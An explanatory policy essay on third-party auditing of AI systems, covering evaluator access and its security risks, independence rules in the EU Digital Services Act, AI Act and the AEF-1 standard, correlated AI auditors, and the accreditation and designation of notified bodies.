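AAL-3 would add continuous monitoring, so that an auditor could confirm there had been no secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 would have to convince someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

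They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at both levels can find mistakes, but neither is good at finding deliberate fraud. This limit matters because one reason to want an outside auditor is that the company may gain by misleading people. The levels within reach are mainly useful against companies that are careless or too optimistic, but they are still valuable because such companies are probably more common than outright frauds.

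A higher assurance level means the auditor is more confident in its findings, not that the company is safer. An auditor could report with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A good report on a frontier developer also doesn't cover a CV screener that uses its model. The model may be well guarded against misuse and still prefer applicants who write like its training data.

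Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale that describes only the access an evaluator gets. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a large jump in capability, and white-box access a model whose release depends on the test results. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, requires "sufficient" technical access for whatever the evaluator is assessing. Defined access levels are useful because a company and its auditor can otherwise both claim that a week of black-box testing was appropriate.

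### The security objection to deep access

Besides the theft of a model's weights, Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it returns. One who sees how the safety filters work could leak ways around them. A malicious evaluator who receives a version of the model that never refuses a request could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

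Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. The CV vendor has a similar but smaller problem, because its test data include real people's employment histories, and privacy law limits who may see them.

The proposed safeguards fall into three groups:

- **Technical.** Auditors can run white-box tests through a controlled interface without ever holding the weights. The company can give them temporary accounts that show only what they need and record everything they open.
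- **Legal.** Contracts can make auditors pay for breaches of confidentiality, and professional bodies could punish them as well.
- **Physical.** Auditors who work at the company's offices can have an escort and use monitored company devices.

Before a company merger, a "clean team" may study a rival's secrets in isolation and report only its conclusions. Its members take no part in decisions where the secrets would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could do the same by letting two or three people see the most sensitive files and giving the rest of the team a summary.

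The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that can watch them can learn what to prepare for next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that hide the tests from the company and the company's secrets from the auditor. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can do both. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

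These safeguards also take up the time of skilled staff, whom the company might prefer to have working on the next release. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden but not remove it.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risks and that the benefits may outweigh the costs, partly because companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. That last point is weak, because companies have usually volunteered only a few days of black-box access, which tells us little about whether they would find white-box access worthwhile. The access that auditors already get in other industries is better evidence, at least for documents, logs and staff interviews. The objection is strongest against direct access to a frontier model's weights, because a leak can't be undone and the technical protections are still experimental.

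The supermarket's auditor can do most of its work without that kind of access. It needs the vendor's records, a few weeks with the version the supermarket uses, and many CVs that weren't used to develop the model.

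## What makes an auditor independent?

The supermarket's auditor could have all the records, time and test CVs it needs and still write a misleading report, because it hopes the vendor will hire it again. Independence rules try to remove reasons like this for going easy on a company. They mostly deal with four threats:

- **A financial stake.** An auditor who owns shares in the vendor loses money if the report is bad. Rules ban such holdings, or at least make the auditor disclose them, and forbid fees that depend on the result.
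- **Reviewing one's own work.** A firm that designed the vendor's bias test won't be keen to call the test useless. Rules keep firms from auditing what they helped build, and from selling advice alongside the audit.
- **Familiarity.** After six years with the same engineers, an auditor may accept explanations that it would once have checked. The usual remedy is rotation, which limits how long one auditor can keep one client.
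- **Fear of losing access.** A company can decline to invite a harsh auditor back. A law or contract can guarantee access for the current audit, but it rarely guarantees the next one.

Some writers think that any contract with the developer compromises an auditor. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, reserve the term "third-party audit" for work by organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer, such as journalists, academics and regulators. They class a hired consulting firm as a second party and warn that it may cater to its client. But they also note that auditors without a contract typically get little access to the data or the model. A rule against contracts would therefore rule out most audits that could check a company's internal records.

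### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has unusually specific independence rules. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the company or any legal entity connected to it. In particular:

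1. The auditor must not have sold them any non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it ends.
2. The auditor must not have carried out these audits for them for more than ten consecutive years.
3. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

The auditor also needs proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, and must not hamper or unduly influence its work.

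The ban on other services covers only work related to the matters under audit. An accounting firm can't advise a platform on content moderation in March and audit it in June, but it can do the platform's taxes throughout, and the tax work may be worth more than the audit. The ten-year limit is also generous. The first platforms came under these rules in 2023, so no auditor can reach the limit until the 2030s.

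The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

Large accounting firms wrote many of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. A number of the reports found that platforms fell short of particular duties, so auditors do sometimes criticize the platforms that pay them. The reports don't show how much more an auditor with no fee at stake would have found, because nobody audited the same platforms under different terms. It is also easier to tell a client that a document is missing than that its recommendation system harms teenagers. Experiments that changed who pays the auditor are better evidence of how payment affects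 findings.

Hartmann and colleagues also report a concern that large platforms could use their market power against their auditors. Article 37 does not stop a platform from replacing an auditor after a negative opinion.

### The AI Act and AEF-1

Article 31 of the AI Act sets the independence rules for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. They also can't do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. Unlike Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, Article 31 doesn't limit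 how many years a body can assess the same provider or mention fees tied to results, though such fees would be hard to reconcile with the body's general duty of impartiality.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, its voluntary standard and checklist for outside evaluators, in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 asks that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they be free to decide on the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Neither EU article explicitly mentions the need for computing power, but an evaluator with too little of it can't run enough tests to provide an effective check.

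AEF-1 is weaker on conflicts of interest, where it relies heavily on disclosure. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticises this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), pointing out that the standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Under that wording, OpenAI could control the finances of an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, provided the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held in it.

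| Threat | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | AI Act, Article 31 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | No conflicts of interest; no fee that depends on the result | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | No control by the evaluated company; disclosure of conflicts |
| Reviewing one's own work | No related services for 12 months before and after | No part in developing or marketing high-risk AI; no conflicting consultancy | Disclosure of current work for the company, but no specific question about past consulting |
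| Familiarity | Ten consecutive years at most | General duty of impartiality | Disclosure of staff who currently work for the company or a direct competitor |
| Fear of losing access | Full access for the current audit | Access rights elsewhere in the Act | Sufficient access for the current evaluation |

None of the three protects an auditor's next engagement.

An auditor's ties to a provider's competitors can call its independence into question. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an assessor. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment. A notified body with a similar investor would struggle to show that it was independent of the provider's competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that the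 public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for somewhat more. It says that frontier developers, whether the company under evaluation or its competitors, should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It isn't clear whether a minority investment like Anthropic's would count as ownership.

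Evaluators who work inside a company see more than visiting evaluators do, but they are also more likely to befriend its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating them to reduce familiarity and capture. However, a new evaluator may need months to learn how the company works. The paper also warns that giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

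### Equity, few clients and job changes

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in her former employer and is paid $50,000 to help audit it. If an alarming report would lower the share price by 5%, writing it would cost her $100,000, twice her fee. Disclosing the shares would alert readers to this incentive but wouldn't remove it.

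The clean solution is for the engineer to sell her shares before the audit starts. If she can't, perhaps because the company is private and restricts sales, she could explain how the training system works and leave the conclusions to the rest of the audit team. American heart specialists have a similar rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panelist with a relevant tie, including one to a competing manufacturer, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Family holdings are harder to police. Bak-Coleman notes that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares to his sister.

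An auditor of frontier AI may depend heavily on each client because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas a financial audit firm can have thousands of clients. Under EU rules, a financial auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. If a new AI audit firm worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and earned the same from each, each would supply about 17% of its fees. The firm would therefore need other kinds of work to get below the 15% threshold for every client.

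Grants can replace fees, but they create dependence on donors. In the first part of the critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes the forum's twelve members as closely tied to one another and to the AI industry through their staff and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety. The second part adds that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator should disclose a major donor's large stake for the same reason it should disclose its own. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into.

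Free computing power and model access also create dependence. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and recorded who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on resources someone else controlled were at most partly independent. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, was more independent because a foundation grant paid for its processors and no technology provider could restrict what it published. The sample is small, and most of the projects weren't audits of a company's product. But an evaluator that tests a model with free credits from the developer faces the same problem, because the developer can stop supplying them.

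**Changing jobs.** AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what this question misses:

- An evaluator helped assess Anthropic while discussing a job there, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher consulted for OpenAI and appears as a contributor on the system card for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
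- An economist left OpenAI and joined METR, a non-profit evaluator, which credited him on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his former job.

These examples show that the checklist is too narrow, but they don't show that anybody softened a finding. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so a reader could learn about the job talks even though the checklist question didn't cover them. A better question would be easy to write. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

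Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. This goes further than disclosure because it would keep people off audits. A two-year ban would be a strong safeguard, but it would also exclude many of the few people who know how these companies work. A sensible compromise would be to permanently ban people from auditing their own work, remove them from an audit as soon as they start discussing a job with the company, and require them to disclose any other potential conflicts of interest from the past four years.

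### Grading independence on three axes

These rules all concern an auditor's financial and personal ties to the company. An auditor with no such ties can still miss a fault if its tools have the same blind spot as the system it is auditing. This matters more as auditors use AI in their audits.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander of Keele University propose giving each audit of an AI agent (a system that uses tools and acts with little supervision) three grades from 0 to 3. The "principal" grade depends on who controls the auditor, the "substrate" grade on how much the auditor's AI has in common with the AI under audit, and the "evidence" grade on who could have tampered with the records.

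| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the two AIs share? | Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The audited system |
| 1 | A second team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
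| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs and locks it |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No AI component, and separate routes to the data | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware behind the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor (3) who runs the auditee's own model (0) on the system's account of its own behaviour (0), the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the lowest because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness to exploit. A captured auditor will sign anything, a model shared with the auditee will miss the same faults, and forged logs will support any claim. If a company refuses to disclose which models and tools it uses, the substrate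 grade can't exceed 1.

Article 37 audits would get at most a 2 for the principal, because the platform hires and pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3, which seems too generous. In the ordinary EU procedure, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, which is a 2 under their own grading definitions.

### Why ten auditors can amount to two

Suppose a company has an AI agent that checks invoices, and ten other agents audit its work. If all ten run on similar models, they will tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent opinions the ten are worth:

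effective number of auditors = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses of any two of them. ρ is 0 when one auditor missing a fault makes another no more or less likely to miss it, and 1 when all the auditors miss the same faults.

The formula is based on how much the average of several auditors' opinions varies by chance. If each auditor misses a fault with probability p, the variance of the average across n independent auditors is p(1 − p) ÷ n. A correlation of ρ between auditors' errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent auditors whose average would have the same variance.

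With ten auditors and a correlation of 0.5:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.8

So the ten auditors are worth fewer than two independent ones. A hundred would be worth 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 1.98. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 2, so the company can never get the equivalent of two independent auditors by adding more auditors of the same kind.

A second reviewer also helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do.

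The value of 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, though, and auditing may be different.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise. Five organisations that share donors, former employers and preferred benchmarks would add less to an audit than five that don't. Nobody seems to have measured how closely such organisations' findings correlate, so we don't know how much less.

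### Which results rest on assumed numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the audited agent had missed. Most of these results depend on numbers that they chose, including:

- how often a reviewer misses a fault (10%);
- how much of this comes from causes the two AIs share (from 90% at substrate grade 0 down to 5% at grade 3);
- how often the auditor reports what it catches (60% for an internal team, 90% for a firm the auditee pays, 100% for an auditor that someone else appoints and pays).

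One case in the model is an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, so 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. With other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting rate, this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems.

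They also find that an internal team with a different model and tamper-proof records catches and reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault, while an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family catches and reports only 8.9% for most types. If true, this would be important because companies tend to think of independence as hiring an outsider. But the result depends on the assumed numbers, and the internal team's figure falls to 30.6% under a more pessimistic assumption about its tools. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, which is much of what a company pays an outside firm for.

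If the operator can rewrite the logs without leaving a trace, an auditor who relies on them won't detect the change, however independent the auditor is. This assumes that detecting the change requires tamper-evident records, which is close to common sense, although an employee might still tell the auditor what happened.

Taking the lowest of the three grades is defensible, but the assumed numbers don't show that it is the best rule. Across all 64 combinations of grades, it overrates an audit's assurance in 27% of cases, while averaging the grades does so in 92%. Multiplying the grades overrates fewer audits (16%) but underrates more. Taking the lowest grade can also rank audits in the wrong order. The internal team with the different model gets an overall grade of 1 because it is internal. Under the same assumptions, it still does better than an audit with a 2 on every axis, which catches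 as few as 45.8% of some types of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades with every report.

One proposal is to replace the current model's assumptions with measurements. Researchers would plant known faults in AI agents, have auditors with different amounts of shared technology look for them, and count which faults each auditor missed. An auditor could catch every fault by flagging every invoice, so the experiment should also count false alarms, which the current model ignores.

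## How is an auditor's competence established?

An auditor can have no ties to a vendor and still not know how to test its software. The supermarket that wants an opinion on its CV screener probably can't tell a good auditor from a bad one, so it has to rely on somebody else's judgement. That judgement has up to three stages:

1. A standards organisation writes down what an auditing firm must be able to do.
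2. An accreditation body checks the firm against that standard.
3. If the law requires the audit, a government designates the firm to carry it out.

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body. The Dutch one is the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA). To evaluate a firm that audits AI systems, RvA assessors read the firm's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and watch them work. National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another.

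Accreditation is evidence of an auditor's competence, but assessors see only a sample of a firm's work. A firm that did well while they were watching can still assign the wrong people to a later audit. *Accreditation of inspection bodies and laboratories*, a guide for businesses from the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, a government body, therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls accreditation "proof" that an organisation works competently, impartially and independently.

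Accreditation alone doesn't make a firm a notified body under the AI Act either. For that, a government has to designate it.

### Certifying a company, certifying a product and running a test

A firm gets its accreditation for a particular kind of work, and each kind has its own standard. For the CV screener, the differences would look like this:

| Standard | Who must meet it | What they would do | What the vendor gets |
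|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Read the vendor's procedures, interview its staff and check its records | A certificate for how the company manages its work |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Compare the tool with stated requirements, often using a laboratory's results | A certificate for the tool |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Run CVs through the tool and measure what happens | A test report |

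A laboratory might report that the tool has a recall of 90%, plus or minus four percentage points. The laboratory has to show that its method is valid and state how uncertain the result is, but it doesn't decide whether 90% is good enough. A product certifier would compare that figure with the minimum in its certification scheme and then grant or refuse a certificate. A management system certifier might never see the figure, because it checks whether the vendor has a sound procedure for testing recall and follows it.

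*Overview of our activities*, published by the Dutch accreditation council RvA, lists 66 accreditations for certifying products and services and 54 for certifying management systems in force at the end of 2025. These cover every subject the council deals with, not just AI. A vendor that advertises an "accredited" audit should therefore be able to say which standard the auditor is accredited against and which subjects the accreditation covers.

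The results of one kind of work can be used in another. For example, a product certifier can take account of a certificate for the vendor's AI management system instead of examining the same procedures again, though it would still need somebody to measure the recall.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is a general standard, and a certification firm can meet it without employing anyone who understands machine learning. Firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, must now also meet ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

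The extra requirements came rather late, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. RvA's *Our customer awareness* reports that three companies had asked about accreditation for the standard around December 2023. The first certifiers had to prepare before there was any international agreement on what they needed to know about AI.

The final draft of the standard, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in January 2025, went beyond ISO/IEC 17021-1 in four main ways:

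- **Knowledge of AI.** Auditors need to know AI's methods and terminology, the laws that apply to it and the client's line of business. So do the people who choose the audit team and the people who decide on the certificate.
- **Limits on other services.** A certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't carry out their internal audits under another name.
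- **Insurance.** The certifier's cover has to be in proportion to its clients' turnover.
- **Audit time.** An annex sets out how many days an audit should take. The calculation uses the number of people involved in the client's AI work and then adjusts for other factors.

It makes sense to require AI knowledge from the person who chooses the audit team, because somebody who can't tell an image recognition system from a language model won't know which specialist to send.

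The draft's weakness is that it listed the subjects a certifier's people should know but let the certifier set "the criteria and depth" for each one. One certifier might accept a week's course where a stricter one would want auditors who have built and tested models. The accreditation body can object, but it would be relying on its own assessors' knowledge of AI, and assessors with that knowledge are also in short supply.

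Headcount is also an imperfect guide to how long an audit should take. A face recognition system built by a start-up with five engineers can deserve more audit time than customer service chatbots built by a bank's team of fifty. The adjustment factors can correct for this if the certifier applies them honestly, but a client that pays by the day has a financial interest in a shorter audit.

### How one team covers several fields

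Nobody is an expert in everything that an AI audit involves, so the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certifier appoint a "competent group" whose members have the necessary skills between them. Those skills depend on the technology, such as computer vision, and on its use, such as detecting fraud.

A notified body assessing software that infers callers' emotions from their voices might need a speech engineer, a statistician, a discrimination lawyer and a security tester. A lead auditor would divide the criteria among them, and each specialist would report what they tested, what they found and how sure they are.

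The lead auditor then has to combine the four reports and check whether the findings in one undermine another. For example, the security tester may find that the vendor's staff can edit the system's logs without leaving a trace, while the statistician, working separately, may have used those logs to calculate that the software is equally accurate for men and women. Both did their jobs well, but the statistician's conclusion is now in doubt. The lead auditor needs to know enough about both subjects to notice this, so project management skills alone are not enough.

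Under Article 33 of the AI Act, a notified body can subcontract parts of an assessment only if the AI system's provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the subcontractors' work. Article 31 requires it to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate that work, and permanent access to staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It therefore can't hand the whole assessment to a subcontractor and approve the results without evaluating them.

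For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise needed. A consortium would need to agree in advance which member signs the report, since otherwise each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

### How a notified body gets its designation

Every EU member state must have at least one notifying authority, a public body that approves and supervises assessors. It can't sell assessments or consultancy. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, Germany plans to use the authorities that already do this for each kind of product. The Bundesnetzagentur, for example, approves assessors of radio equipment and will also do so for AI in that equipment.

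The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, sets out the procedure:

1. The firm applies in the country where it is established. It states which assessment procedures and which types of AI system it claims to be competent for.
2. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. If it doesn't, it must supply other documents showing that it meets the requirements of Article 31.
3. The notifying authority checks the application, or the state can have its national accreditation body do this. The officials who make the decision can't be the ones who carried out the check.
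4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, using the official codes for the types of AI the firm may assess.
5. The Commission and the other states can object within two weeks if the firm has an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it relies on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

Accreditation is optional, although it saves time. Approval without it matters for small specialist firms, which may be competent but lack the money or time for full accreditation. A state that approves a firm this way must give the Commission and the other states evidence of the firm's competence and explain how it will continue to supervise the firm.

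The codes limit a firm's designation to what it is competent to assess. For example, expertise in pacemakers alone doesn't qualify a firm to assess the neural network inside one. The Commission can add or remove codes as the technology changes.

Notified bodies, the firms that already assess medical devices, toys and other regulated products, can temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate AI designation. Their existing approval must have included a check of their independence and their staff's competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, they can make a single application covering both laws.

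According to the European Union's explanation of the July 2026 amendments, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The rules for AI in products won't apply until August 2028, about six months after it expires. The power may therefore be most useful to manufacturers who want an early assessment, and less useful in the rush before the deadline.

### How a notified body can lose its designation

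Article 36 of the AI Act requires a notifying authority to investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements. The body gets a chance to reply. The authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. If it does, the body must tell the affected providers within ten days.

The authority must assess how its decision affects the certificates the body has issued, and make the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. If the body has lost its designation altogether, each remaining certificate can stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for it. This gives providers time to find a new assessor, if one has capacity.

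Article 37 of the AI Act lets the Commission investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, because a country might be reluctant to act against one of its own companies. The Commission can ask the member state to fix the problem. If the state does nothing, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

This is a sensible backstop, but it depends on someone noticing the incompetence first. The Act gives the authorities strong powers to punish a bad notified body but much less help in finding one, and a bad assessment of an emotion recognition system won't necessarily cause an accident that makes the news.

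### How many auditors there are

On 10 March 2026, the testing company DEKRA announced that it had become the first firm accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act (DEKRA, 2026). Two weeks later, the British standards and certification company BSI announced a temporary accreditation for the same work (BSI, 2026). The Dutch council granted both accreditations, which cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

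Neither announcement mentions designation. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in its response to the 2026 amendments that designation procedures could start only once the necessary EU and national measures were in place, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, few, if any, notified bodies have been designated for AI as of December 2026, even though the Act's designation rules have applied since August 2025.

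In 2025, the Dutch council took an average of 11 months to accredit a new customer, according to RvA's *Optimization of our services*. Extending an existing customer's accreditation to a new subject took six months, up from five the year before, an increase the council blames on staff leaving. A faster route, in which customers book the assessors' time in advance, took 87 days on average, but only 12 customers had chosen it.

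Those averages cover all subjects, and accreditation for AI could well take longer. Even at the average pace, a new firm that applied in January 2027 would be accredited in December 2027, the month when the rules for biometric systems start to apply. It would still need to be designated before it could assess any systems.

Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the August 2028 deadline for products approaches, because firms will have less than two years to get their designations and then carry out the assessments, and because the late standards will make each assessment more complicated. The Dutch figures suggest that this worry is fair, although Team-NB's members have a reason to sound alarmed because they want an easier path to designation. Some demand for accreditation is also uncertain, and in its *Call for interest* the RvA asks whether any firms want accreditation to assess machine-learning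 safety components in machinery.

The Commission could clarify the requirements. In its original proposal for the amendments, available on the parliamentary information site IPEX, it said it planned to write guidelines on the competence and designation of assessors.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the people outside the big developers who can evaluate a frontier model. As an indication of scale, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, just before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

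If a reasonably thorough audit of one developer takes ten specialists half a year, it requires five person-years of work. Auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once would then take 30 person-years, which would occupy nearly the whole EU unit for a year. The ten specialists are a guess, but this rough estimate would have to be far too high for there to be no shortage. Any list of approved frontier auditors will therefore be short for some time.

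Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, had already warned that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of people able to do them, and that competition for those people would make audits slower and more expensive. They suggested public funding for training, and retraining auditors from other fields. An experienced financial auditor already knows how to test a company's records and when to distrust a manager's explanation, which is a good part of an AI auditor's job. But she would need a long time to learn how to design a test of whether a model can help someone write malware.

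### Who audits the auditors?

Accreditation bodies mainly assess whether a firm can do good audits. Several proposals would add a body to review the quality of completed audits or keep audit methods up to date.

The best-known model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, which the United States created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. It registers the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, sets standards for their work, and inspects some finished audits. It can fine a firm or bar it from the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises the board and approves its rules.

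Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The non-profit could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. They want it to be outside the government so that it can change its methods as fast as companies change their models.

An AI version of the PCAOB could inspect a finished audit by reading the auditor's notes, rerunning a few of the tests and asking why the auditor left something out. This is the strongest of the proposals because inspectors would examine the work itself. However, there are very few audits to inspect so far. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the auditors do, and the board would be hiring them from the same small pool.

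Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and with endorsements for particular specialisms. An auditing firm could be qualified to test a model's hacking abilities without being qualified to judge biological risks. They propose that the AI evaluation community set up the programme. That is the quickest way to start, but the field is so small that the people granting accreditation would often be colleagues, rivals or former employees of the people receiving it. An outside body should take over the decisions fairly early on.

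In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the number and quality of audits. Insurers are the most promising funders because an insurer that relies on a bad audit may have to pay for the resulting damage.

Another proposal is an AI audit standards board, which the researcher David Manheim and several co-authors put forward in 2024. Its main job would be to keep revising the methods auditors use. They worry that one-off standards will multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. Continual revision would address a weakness of the PCAOB model, because an inspector who enforces an obsolete test makes matters worse. But a board that only writes standards can't do much about an auditor who ignores them, so it would work better as part of an oversight body than as a substitute for one.

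The British government has started with individual auditors. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, a broad term for checking and reporting on AI systems, set out a plan to convene organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a description of the skills the work requires. Professional certification or registration could follow. This approach is slower and gentler than creating a regulator, with the advantage that nobody has to decide now exactly what a qualified AI auditor must know.

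### Do credentials protect weak methods and established firms?

Credentials can keep inadequate tests in use indefinitely. If a licence requires auditors to master today's tests, people will learn those tests, build businesses around them and resist replacing them. Customers may also choose the approved method over a better one, because the approved method gets them the certificate.

Competence is harder to establish in AI auditing because experts don't agree on the right methods, so nobody can certify that an auditor knows them. Faveri and colleagues note that there are countless tests for bias, and that it is unclear which tests suit which systems or whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%.

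Private certificates can also become easier to earn over time, because programmes that compete for students can attract them by being cheaper and quicker, and quality may fall as a result. Faveri and colleagues mention two early programmes, one from an association of privacy professionals and one from an association of algorithmic auditors, and expect more to follow. They recommend that governments set a minimum for training and credentials. The EU's system has some protection against falling quality because national accreditation bodies don't compete with each other for business. Still, after a quarter of respondents to its 2025 customer surveys felt it didn't represent their interests adequately, the Dutch council wondered whether the problem was being both a regulator and a service provider. That dissatisfaction may just be a result of the council doing its job as a regulator.

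Some evidence supports the objection about established firms. At the Dutch council, a firm with an existing accreditation has a head start of about five months over a newcomer. The first two firms accredited for biometric AI are both large, long-established testing companies. Insurance proportional to clients' turnover would be a serious obstacle for a ten-person non-profit that wanted to certify one of the world's largest companies.

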